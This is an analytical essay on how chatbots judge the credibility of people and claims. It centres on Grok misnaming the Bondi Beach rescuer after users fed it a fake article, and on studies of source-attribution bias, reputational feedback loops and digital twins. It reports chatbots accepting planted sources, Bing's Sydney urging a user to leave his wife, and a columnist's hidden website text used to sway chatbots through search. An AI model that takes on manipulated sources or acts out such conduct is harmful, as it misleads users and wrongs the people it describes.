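| About 6:45 pm | Ahmed disarms the gunman |
| 9:46 pm | The Crabtree article is on X by this time |
| About 11 pm | The television network 7News has named Ahmed, and experts have identified The Daily as a fake news site |
| 12:20 am | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, calls the Crabtree story AI-generated disinformation |
| 12:25 am | Grok names Crabtree in a reply for the first time |
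| 4 am | Grok is still naming Crabtree in some replies, hours after calling the story fake in others |

The right name had been public for well over an hour when Grok began giving the wrong one. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* describes what appears to be the first exchange. Two users were offended by a popular post that presented Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One told Grok to give the hero's real name, and Grok correctly named Ahmed. The other then gave Grok the contents of the fake article, and it replied that Crabtree had tackled the gunman, had been visited by the prime minister and was in line for a bravery medal.

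Readers could tell that the article was bad without knowing anything about either man. Atkinson points out that it put the attack on Saturday at 2:47 pm, but the shooting began on Sunday at about 6:40 pm. It said that Crabtree had pinned the gunman to the ground until other bystanders came to help, but in the video the gunman walks away. Startup Daily noticed that it also named a former police commissioner as the current one. One post with more than 80,000 views, examined in DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025), combined the invented name with details of the real man's life, describing Crabtree as a father of two who owned a fruit shop.

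Grok also reportedly misjudged an image of one of the wounded, Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer who had recently moved to Australia. Ostrovsky took a photograph of himself covered in blood and gave a television interview at the scene with his head bandaged. Conspiracy theorists called him a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim. *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* (Wise, 2025) reports that a user asked Grok about an image of the bloodied Ostrovsky, "Does this image appear staged?", and that Grok reportedly said yes. A misinformation website then cited the answer as evidence that the attack was a hoax.

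A second picture showed a make-up artist painting blood onto a smiling Ostrovsky. This one was fake, but Grok described it to users as "consistent with a real photo", according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025).

### How the correction came

Grok's answers improved gradually after users repeatedly corrected it. It first hedged between the two names, then began calling the Crabtree story AI-generated fake news. When Information Age asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok credited Ahmed and explained where the false name had come from. It withdrew the cyclone claim only after another user pressed it to look again. Users had therefore caused and corrected Grok's errors in much the same way. A chatbot doesn't normally carry a correction from one conversation into the next, which may be why Grok could call Crabtree an invention and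 later present him as real.

xAI, the company that develops Grok, did not explain any of this. Reporters who asked for comment received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies."

Volunteers on X also correct posts by writing short Community Notes. X attaches a note to a post only if raters who have disagreed about other notes agree that it is helpful. Indicator found 358 notes about Ahmed and Crabtree from 14 to 16 December, and on the day of the attack more than 11% of all notes were about Ahmed. RMIT's *The Repost #05* (2025) calculated that X had published only about 8% of notes in the two years to July 2025, and that more than 87% had not received enough ratings to be classed as helpful or unhelpful. At that rate, X would have published about 29 of the 358. The real number may well be higher, because more people rate notes on a story this big.

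Grok may be reducing volunteer participation in Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected what participation would have been if Grok had never arrived on X. The actual numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than projected.

Grok itself probably did modest damage. Startup Daily's writer didn't think Grok's false answers had spread widely, and thought most people were using them to support what they already believed. By contrast, a single post naming Crabtree had more than 2,000 reposts, according to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*.

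### Did Grok find Ahmed an implausible hero?

One possible but unconfirmed explanation is that Grok made a faulty plausibility judgement. It may have learned stereotypes about Muslim immigrants that made it less likely to identify a man called Ahmed as an Australian hero, so it named somebody else.

Many people did reason like this. Taouk, Workman and Hair (2025), in *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack*, found racist and Islamophobic posts, seen by hundreds of thousands of people, denying that Ahmed was Middle Eastern. The fake article credited a "born and bred Sydneysider" instead. Even the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at first told journalists that the bystander was Jewish, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025).

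The evidence suggests that Grok simply failed to recognise what was happening in the video, which is a different mistake from doubting that a particular man would do it. Its palm-tree answer didn't mention anyone's name, origin or religion. When a user asked for the man's name, Grok gave the right one, and it changed its answer only after someone gave it a planted source. If Grok had a strong prior against Ahmed, it should have shown up in the first answer.

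KnowTechie reported that Grok made unrelated mistakes the same Sunday, misidentifying famous footballers and confusing abortion medication with painkillers that are safe in pregnancy. For Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*, reporters showed the fake picture of Ostrovsky to ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and all three, like Grok, accepted it as real. Claude took it for a photograph from a film set. Gemini could check for the invisible watermark that Google's image tools add, and found it. The watermark was evidence of where the picture came from, while the other three chatbots had judged how it looked.

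Grok may still have been biased. A stereotype could have made it more likely to accept the Crabtree article without affecting its first answer. Grok's two errors about Ostrovsky also both supported the story that he had faked his injuries, though the wording of the question may explain the first error, since the user had asked whether the picture looked staged.

xAI could provide better evidence by publishing what Grok had retrieved before each reply. Any reasoning Grok wrote before answering might mention Ahmed's background as a reason for doubt, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A name-swap test could also check whether an equally flimsy article would have led Grok to replace an Edward with an Ahmed. The test would need many runs, because Information Age saw Grok accept some of the misinformation that several accounts fed it and reject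 the rest.

Even a model with a strong stereotype should have got the name right if it had weighed the evidence properly. Suppose it began by thinking a man like Crabtree four times as likely as a man like Ahmed to have tackled the gunman. The odds on Ahmed are then 1 to 4. Suppose also that a national network is 100 times as likely to name Ahmed if he is the right man as if he isn't. Its report raises the odds to 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. The fake article should barely change that figure, since anyone could have written it on the day whoever the rescuer was. (The numbers are invented, but the stereotype would have to be extreme to survive a report from a good source.)

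### Why obscurity still matters

Ahmed's obscurity probably did not cause the palm-tree error, but it meant Grok had no prior information about him to check the Crabtree story against. This is a general problem for people with less public documentation.

The small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained did better on facts that appeared often in their training text, and much larger models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and his birthplace, Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

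Questions about obscure subjects do not seem to be inherently harder. When people answered one of the same sets of questions with the relevant background text in front of them, they did best on the rare subjects. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had many such documents removed, so the link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy is probably causal.

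When a subject and an answer had appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject no longer predicted whether the model would get the answer right. A model can therefore be unreliable about whether someone did a particular thing even when many documents mention that person, which matters for anyone who is known for one thing and accused of another.

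Other researchers, including Mallen and colleagues in 2023, soon found the same weakness. *CoLoTa* (2025) extends the question from remembering facts about rare subjects to commonsense reasoning about them, which is closer to what a plausibility judgement requires. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That projection was based on BLOOM and is now old, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, concludes that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist even though larger models have improved average performance. Familiarity also affects whether a model can name the author of a passage.

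Searching helps because, as Kandpal and colleagues found, a model depends much less on its training when a search tool finds a relevant document. But a relevant document can be false, as the Crabtree article was.

A model could at least detect when it lacks information about someone. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that researchers can try to interpret. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. These patterns also influenced whether a chat version of the model refused to answer. The researchers' initial analysis of the mechanism suggests that the patterns interfere with the parts of the model that normally carry facts about a name forward to the answer.

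A developer could use such a signal to make a chatbot say that it has no information about a person, or to trigger a search. The signal would not have shown whether Ahmed or Crabtree was the Bondi rescuer, because a model trained before the attack would have had no record of either man as a rescuer. And once a user has pasted in an article about Crabtree, the model can take details from the article instead of recalling them.

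Readers could tell them apart by checking other people's reporting. Schenk (2025), in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, searched Google News for Crabtree's name together with "Bondi" and found only fact-checks, stories that mentioned Ahmed and a report about Grok's mistake. It would be normal for an IT worker to have had no press coverage before the attack, but established outlets would normally have named him once he became a national hero.

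A model without a prior about a person may rely on whatever source it finds first, or on what it has learned about groups, using the person's name as a clue to ethnicity, religion or class. Du and colleagues saw something similar to the first possibility when their model's answers changed more for invented names than for familiar ones. The Bondi record also fits the first possibility, but it doesn't rule out the second. Both are bad for the person concerned, because a stranger can supply the source by creating a website, and people can't choose the stereotypes that others' writing has linked to their names.

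### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes one way that disbelief can wrong a person. A speaker suffers what she calls testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give the speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. An innocent mistake about someone's honesty doesn't count. Her best-known example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury will not believe Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite good evidence that he is telling the truth. Fricker thinks this wrongs him as a knower, someone able to pass on knowledge to others.

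Ahmed's case fits the definition badly because he was in hospital and had not given Grok any account to reject. Grok credited his actions to a man who did not exist. Ostrovsky's case is a closer match. He had given his own account of his injuries in an interview and a photograph, and Grok reportedly labelled an image of him covered in blood as staged or fake in a reply to a user. Wong's *'Millimetres from death'* reports that he still had bullet fragments in his head when he first saw the fake pictures of himself.

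It is harder to say whether Grok could be prejudiced. For Fricker, a prejudice is a judgement that resists evidence because the person holding it is emotionally invested in it. Grok presumably has no such investment. But she also allows that stereotypes can distort a hearer's judgement through images the hearer has absorbed from society and doesn't consciously believe. This applies well to language models, since they learn associations from other people's writing, and those associations can affect their output whether or not the models believe anything.

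One could therefore drop the emotional requirement for machines and keep the rest. A chatbot would then commit something like testimonial injustice if it gave people's word less weight because of their group and kept doing so despite good evidence. A critic might reply that this removes the insult, which is central to the wrong, because a chatbot no more insults people than a faulty thermometer insults a patient. But people quote chatbots, unlike thermometers, as authorities on who is lying, and the loss of credibility with other people is real whatever is going on inside the machine.

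The looser definition seems worth having, mainly because researchers can test whether a case meets it. On the public evidence, though, Grok's treatment of Ostrovsky doesn't, because nobody has shown that Grok would have accepted the same photograph as genuine if the survivor had come from a different background.

The prejudice of the people using Grok is much easier to show. Startup Daily describes a user who replied to a popular post about Ahmed and insisted that the hero was an IT professional called Edward Crabtree. The user then replied to their own comment to ask Grok who Edward Crabtree was, in order to get an answer naming him as the hero. If anyone in that exchange committed an injustice of Fricker's kind, the user did, and Grok's answer made the denial of Ahmed's role look independently confirmed. xAI also bears some responsibility for a system that presents one user's new claim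 to everyone else as settled fact.

### Fame has its own dangers

These problems also affect well-known people. Forgers prefer to target them because an invented remark by a senator gets more attention than one by a shopkeeper. According to AAP's *Patterns of misinformation swirl around Bondi massacre*, fake audio released after the attack attributed invented statements to the prime minister, the premier of New South Wales and a police chief. Elmas (2025), in *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation*, traced a fake quotation in which Senator Pauline Hanson called the prime minister a "spineless coward" to a group of Facebook pages run from Vietnam. Hanson leads a party that opposes the government, so the quotation could easily have passed a check based only on whether it sounded like her. Models also have stronger priors about famous people, which can make them less likely to accept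 a true report.

But famous people usually have better means of correcting the record. A senator has a press office, her speeches are on file, and fact-checkers watch for fake quotations. Ahmed got similar protection only because his story drew worldwide attention. By the next day Australia's home affairs minister had confirmed his name at a press conference, and the premier had visited him in hospital and posted a photograph.

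Naveed Akram, a 30-year-old man living in New South Wales, had the same name as one of the attackers. Users who searched for the attacker on Facebook found his page and spread his picture, and CBS News repeated the false claim that he was the attacker. He had to post a video to explain that he was somebody else.

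## Fact-checking systems that learn a speaker's record

Grok had almost no information about Ahmed al Ahmed. An automated fact-checker has much more to use when the speaker is a national politician, because human fact-checkers have already rated dozens of the politician's statements and a program can count those ratings. Researchers tried this years before ChatGPT appeared, and their results show why a record that looks objective can still mislead.

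### Counting past falsehoods

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements that the American site PolitiFact had rated, mostly between 2007 and 2016. Each statement has one of six labels: pants on fire (the worst rating), false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true. The dataset also gives the speaker's job, party, home state and "credit history", which counts the speaker's statements under every label except "true". Mitt Romney's history, for example, has 19 statements rated pants on fire, 32 false, 34 barely true, 58 half true and 33 mostly true. Because the true statements are missing, the history makes every speaker look less accurate than PolitiFact found them. *Speaker2Credit*, a later lookup table built partly from LIAR, adds the missing count.

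Wang trained programs to predict the label, first from the words alone and then with information about the speaker. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for about 20.8% of the test statements. The best program that used only words got 27.0% right. Adding the credit history gave 24.1%, and adding every kind of speaker information gave 27.4%. The gain from 27.0% to 27.4% is about five more correct answers out of 1,283, though Wang describes it as a significant improvement. On a second set of held-out statements, the program with all the information did slightly worse than the one with only words.

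Long, Lu and colleagues got a much larger gain from the same data in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (2017). Their program scored 25.5% with words alone, 27.9% with the speaker's party, job and location, and 41.5% once they added the credit history.

That jump may be partly an illusion. Wang warned that each speaker's counts include the statement a program is trying to judge, so researchers must subtract it first. Long and colleagues don't say whether they did. LIAR has 3,341 speakers, with fewer than four statements each on average, so many speakers probably appear only once. If the statement wasn't subtracted, a single 1 under "false" in such a speaker's history would reveal that the answer is "false", and a row of zeros would reveal that it is "true". Long and colleagues also used a different kind of neural network, which could explain some of the gain,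 but it is suspicious that the history helped so much in their test and not at all in Wang's.

Subtracting the current statement may not be enough either. LIAR seems to give each speaker one total for the whole period, which would let a program use verdicts from 2015 to judge a statement from 2008.

*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), which tested GPT-4 on LIAR, left out the credit history, partly because PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random. Suppose a senator makes 1,000 factual statements in a year and 50 are false. If fact-checkers examine 30 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones, 75% of the statements in her record will be false, compared with 5% of all her factual statements that year. A program trained on such records can predict PolitiFact's verdicts on the statements PolitiFact selects, but still be badly wrong about her other statements. The paper also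 notes that a history is useless for speakers nobody has checked, such as new bot accounts, and that using one raises ethical problems.

### When the news about a name changes

A program can pick up a reputation even if nobody gives it a list of past ratings. In Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, the reputation came from the names that appeared in news stories, whoever was speaking. The researchers counted real and fake stories on Weibo, a Chinese social network:

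| Name in the story | Stories, 2010–2017 | Fake | Stories, 2018 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Jack Ma | 28 | 57% | 10 | 30% |

A detector trained on the earlier stories, where Trump's name appeared in 28 real stories and one fake, would learn that his name was a sign of real news. If it relied on the name, it would be wrong about most of the 2018 stories. This could happen without Trump or Messi doing anything, because the change was in what other people invented about them.

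To reduce the problem, Zhu and colleagues trained two networks together. One received the whole story and the other only the names in it, and their scores were combined during training with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The second network could learn which names went with real or fake news, so training pushed the first network less toward learning the same link. After training, the researchers used only the first network. Across five detectors, this raised the main accuracy measure, which gives real and fake stories equal weight, by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on Weibo stories from 2018. The gains were smaller on a dataset of English celebrity gossip. The first network still received the names, so the method reduced its reliance on them but did not eliminate it.

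These detectors are obsolete. A current chatbot can search for evidence about a claim, which none of them did. But it was also trained on a lot of text about Trump and Messi, and it has no separate names-only network that a developer can remove.

### The same words under different names

Researchers can test whether a name affects a language model's verdict by keeping the text fixed and changing only its stated source. Most such experiments have varied the group named as the source rather than the individual.

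In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, including no source, "a person", "a person from China" and another AI model, which produced 192,000 ratings. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, and most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, where it fell by about 6 percentage points overall. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

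DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwanese independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation suggests that the score fell because a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. It is reasonable to ask whether a Chinese author would plausibly write the statement, but the answer has no bearing on whether the statement is right. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the research, advises users to ask a model to evaluate a text twice, with and without the source.

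Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025), in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, used tasks that mostly have a right answer. They showed five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem and asked which student had written each. The models attributed the fewest correct solutions in mathematics and coding to Black students. In one set of mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo attributed 82% of the correct solutions to white students. The models should have refused to guess, but GPT-4o refused in only 14% of mathematics cases and 28% of coding cases, and the others refused rarely or never.

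The researchers also asked the models to grade identical work under different ethnic and gender labels. The effect was smaller here, but grades changed more often than when the researchers swapped meaningless placeholders. The largest preference was in essay marking, where the same essays tended to score higher when the author was labelled Hispanic rather than Asian. Asking the models for written reasons reduced their bias in guessing who wrote what, but had almost no effect on the grades.

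Attributing a motion to a political party has a similar effect. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, with each motion attributed to different parties. GPT-4o-mini was strongly biased against right-wing parties in all three countries.

Group results can't establish how a model treats a particular person, because a named politician has a voting record, old scandals and perhaps a history of lying, as well as a party and a nationality. Two studies from 2026 come closer to showing how models treat individuals.

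Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes an exploratory audit in which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o rated the strength of political arguments from 0 to 1. Claude gave an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt 0.65 without a source and 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats, remarking that the position didn't fit her party. In another conversation, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. Claude had counted the surprising position against the argument in Esken's case, but in Lindner's it counted the surprise in the argument's favor, reasoning that the economic problem must be serious if even he wanted reform. Loi showed Claude the different names one after another within the same conversation, so the order could have affected the ratings.

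A larger follow-up with separate conversations mostly compared organisations. GPT-6 Sol scored a national-security argument 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.742 under CODEPINK and 0.721 under College Republicans, which suggests that the effect of the source depended on the argument attributed to it, not on a general distrust of CODEPINK. GPT-4o showed little sign of this pattern on any pair of sources.

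In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested how naming a politician as the author of a post affected simulated readers' support for it. They took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three largest parties, removed the leaders' and parties' names, and presented each post without an author and under each leader's name. gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, played 791 invented readers based on descriptions of their lives and values. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the conservative opposition leader, lowered support by an average of 0.10. Naming Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party VOX, lowered it by 0.19. Between 65% and 70% of the responses stayed the same.

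The penalties were largest when the attribution was implausible, for example when a post that spoke for the government appeared under an opposition leader's name. A plausibility judgement may have affected a verdict on something else here, as with DeepSeek and Taiwan, but the plausible and implausible groups contained different posts, which could also explain the difference. Characters on the left reduced their support least for Sánchez and those on the right least for Feijóo, except on corruption, where all of them penalised every leader. Because the model was imitating partisans, the averages don't show how much it would trust these leaders when answering as itself.

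*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers far more people, with a balanced set of 984 politicians. Yeste and colleagues summarise it as finding that language models tend to penalise right-wing politicians and favour left-wing ones.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions of recent US administrations twice a day for 30 days, from −5 (most harmful) to +5 (most beneficial). Barack Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Joe Biden's +2.04, and Donald Trump's −0.67 in his first term and −2.95 in his second. The chatbots agreed closely, and two of them gave the same action opposite signs on the same day only about 4% of the time.

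But each president had a different list of actions, so we can't tell from the scores how much the name mattered and how much the policies did. Agreement among chatbots doesn't resolve this either, because they may have learned the same opinions from the same text. A fair test would need invented or little-known actions that any of the presidents could plausibly have taken.

These results are good evidence that a stated source can change how a model rates a text, but weaker evidence about fact-checking. The experiments with named politicians measured the strength of arguments or support for posts, and none had a model judge whether a particular politician's factual claim was true. Researchers could easily run that experiment with claims already known to be true or false.

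### How a bad record can grow by itself

If a model does lean on a person's record, reputational entrenchment could follow in five steps:

1. Articles and old fact-checks give a person a reputation for inaccuracy.
2. A model learns the reputation in training or finds it in a search.
3. The person makes a new claim, and the model rejects it partly because of the reputation.
4. Someone publishes the rejection, or a database stores it.
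5. The next model, or the next search, treats it as further evidence that the person is unreliable.

Anna and Ben are two invented speakers. A fact-checking program has recorded eight true claims and two false ones for Anna, and two true claims and eight false ones for Ben. From now on, everything either of them says is true. Each new claim comes with modest supporting evidence (a likelihood ratio of 3). The program takes its prior odds from the speaker's record, updates them on the evidence, and marks the claim true if the resulting probability is above 50%.

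Anna's record gives odds of 8 to 2, or 4. The evidence multiplies these by 3 to give 12, a probability of 92%, so the program marks her claim true. Ben's odds are 2 to 8, or 0.25, which the same evidence raises only to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The program marks his claim false and adds it to his record, which is now two true and nine false. His next claim, just as accurate and well supported, gets a probability of 40%.

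After Anna and Ben each make ten true claims, Anna's record is 18 true and two false, and Ben's is two true and 18 false. The program now gives Anna's next claim a probability of 96% and Ben's 25%. Anyone looking at the records would conclude that Ben had become less honest.

The loop also protects Anna when she makes a false claim. Even if the evidence is three times as likely to exist if the claim is false, her original record leads the program to give the claim a 57% probability of being true. The program therefore marks it true and improves her record.

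Better evidence can stop this, especially if it comes early. At the start, the system would have accepted Ben's true claim with any likelihood ratio above 4. After ten wrong verdicts, the ratio has to be above 9.

It also matters what the program writes down. The table shows Ben's position after the same ten true claims if the program stores different things:

| What the program adds to the record | Ben's record | Probability given to his next claim |
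|---|---|---|
| Its own true-or-false verdicts | 2 true, 18 false | 25% |
| Nothing | 2 true, 8 false | 43% |
| Its probabilities, as fractions of a claim | 7.4 true, 12.6 false | 64% |
| Outcomes that someone else has confirmed | 12 true, 8 false | 82% |

Storing probabilities helps because the program no longer records a claim with a 43% chance of being true as false. Ben's fourth claim then passes 50%. Using confirmed outcomes works faster, since his second claim already passes 50%. It is also the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on the program's own judgement.

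The confirmation has to be independent, but a fact-checking system's search may favour its model's existing judgements. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system in which Llama 3.1 first writes an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then uses it to search for real evidence. When they told the model to write articles supporting or refuting the same claims, about half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each side. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it judged false, which biases the search against that claim.

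The final verdicts still stayed fairly stable, which suggests that a biased search doesn't always produce a wrong answer. The study compared claims rather than speakers, so it doesn't show whether the model refuses more often for people with bad reputations.

Nobody seems to have followed a real person's reputation through successive models, so the whole loop is still a hypothesis, though some of its steps have happened. A misinformation website used Grok's reported verdict on Arsen Ostrovsky, the lawyer wounded at Bondi, as evidence that he had faked his injuries. And in the Spanish experiment, the model's picture of the politicians was out of date. Its right-wing characters' ranking of the three leaders matched that of right-wing respondents in every monthly survey from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 since then, as real right-wing Spaniards' opinion of Abascal improved.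 The model's knowledge ended in June 2024. A model's picture of a person who becomes more honest could be out of date in the same way.

### Kevin Roose and the hostile chatbots

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, made the best-known complaint about having a reputation among chatbots. In February 2023 he published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The story was widely covered, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot.

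In August 2024, Roose wrote that chatbots from other companies now seemed to dislike him. When asked about him, a version of Meta's Llama 3 produced a tirade that ended with a declaration of hatred. He suspected that newer models had learned from the coverage to associate him with Sydney's downfall.

This is a plausible example of the first two steps of the loop, but not of the later ones. A single event generated a lot of text, which may have influenced later answers about Roose. His evidence was a collection of conversations, with no comparison to other journalists who had criticised AI. Asking a chatbot about its feelings also invites role-play, and Llama may have been playing an AI with a grudge. Nobody tested whether the chatbots were less likely to treat Roose's reporting as true, which would be the most important harm.

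Roose then tried to repair his reputation. Among other things, he put flattering text about himself on his website in white letters that human visitors wouldn't see, and some chatbots began to describe him more warmly. If hidden text caused the change, it must have reached the chatbots through search, because retraining would normally take much longer. In that case, someone with an unfair reputation could improve it quickly by editing their website, but so could a habitual liar.

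### Why not ignore the record?

The obvious way to prevent entrenchment is to judge every claim without regard to who made it. The objection is that a history of lying is evidence, and a fact-checker that ignores it will believe liars too often.

Ben's numbers support this objection if one assumption changes. Suppose he deserves his record, and 80% of his new claims will be false as well. For a claim with the same modest evidence, the right answer is then 43%. A program that ignored his record and started from even odds would give the claim 75% and accept it. It would also accept all his similar claims, and more than half of them would be false. Ben would have little reason to stop, since being caught would never make his next lie less likely to be accepted. Anna would get no benefit from her years of being careful.

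Loi makes a more general version of the argument. When a model can check something directly, such as a mathematical proof, the author's identity adds nothing. But most claims are testimony, so the listener has to rely partly on the speaker. If a minister describes an unrecorded private meeting, her past honesty may be among the best evidence available. Saying something unexpected can also make a speaker more credible, much as in the criterion of embarrassment. For example, a conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may lose friends and donors. Loi adds that this works only if the institute really made the argument and lost something by it, and that doubts about who said something shouldn't lower the score for the argument itself.

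This defence seems right about credibility, particularly where direct evidence is scarce, but it doesn't justify the records that automated systems have used so far. LIAR's counts left out true statements and came from claims that fact-checkers had picked because they looked doubtful. What a language model has learned about a politician is worse in one respect, because it mixes proven lies with opponents' accusations, jokes and old gossip. A politician can dispute a PolitiFact rating by pointing to the statement and the evidence, but she can't dispute an impression that a model formed from thousands of documents in the same way. Users who read the verdict also can't tell how much of it came from her record.

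## Experiments that predict what one person will do

A politician's record can only help a model judge a new claim about her if it predicts what she will do next. Researchers have measured how well language models predict individuals, though mostly with paid volunteers instead of politicians. They give a model one person's past answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) calls the result a digital twin. The volunteers answer the new questions too, so the researchers can compare each twin's answers with the volunteer's own.

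These tests give the models better information than a chatbot usually has. A twin often gets hours of someone's own answers, whereas a chatbot asked about a senator relies mostly on what other people have written about her, and it may have almost no information about a private person.

### Interviews and questionnaires

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. Simulations based on the transcripts then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. The simulations reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. The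 study became known for this finding under its original title, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*.

That 85% is the share of answers the simulations got right divided by the share participants repeated when asked again. In the version from November 2026, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers and simulations based on the interviews matched 69.4%, a ratio of about 87%. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, a ratio of about 75%. The interviews took the model halfway from that baseline to the participants' own consistency. Simulations that had only demographic facts barely beat the baseline, at 60.4%, and those with both an interview and survey answers did best, at 72.8%.

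Interviewees stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered the score only to 67.1%.

The extra information didn't help the model predict choices about money. Participants also played five economic games with real payoffs, and no simulation came closer to their choices than predicting the average choice in each game. The participants were fairly consistent, so their choices weren't just random. The simulations behaved too much like players who only want to maximise their earnings. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* that two hours of interview don't come close to capturing a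 whole person, but seem to be enough to get a sense of someone's attitudes. A question about what a person would do is arguably closer to the games than to the survey, because people risk nothing by expressing an attitude.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used questionnaires instead. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. This took each person 2.4 hours on average, including a final session that repeated some of the questions. A model received most of a person's answers and predicted the rest. Its average accuracy was 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when they repeated the same tasks. Random guessing scored 59.2%, so the model's improvement over guessing was a little more than half of what it would have needed to match people's own consistency.

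The twins were bad at imitating choices that seem unwise. One question described a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. About 45% of participants also supported more deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them. A model with these tendencies will underestimate how likely any person is to do something foolish or hold certain opinions.

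### A typical answer or a particular person

Toubia and colleagues calculated accuracy from the distance between two answers:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (width of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that misses by one point scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This is a sensible measure of closeness, but a model can score well on it without learning anything about the individual. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also received higher predictions. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the predictions don't separate people who gave high answers from those who gave low ones.

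Suppose five people rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to return a lost wallet full of cash. One model predicts the typical answer for everyone, while another predicts each person's answer separately.

| | Real answer | Typical guess | Personal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Ema | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Femi | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Goran | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | 87% | 67% |
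| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

The typical guess scores much better on accuracy, although it would be the same for any five people. (Its correlation is undefined because the guesses don't vary, but researchers can count it as zero.) The personal forecasts are two points too low for everyone, but they rank the five people in the right order, with Goran the least likely to return the wallet. Adding two points to each would make them exactly right. Adding the same number to every typical guess would still leave Goran and Carla with identical forecasts. The typical guess is also furthest off for Goran, the one person who differs much from the rest.

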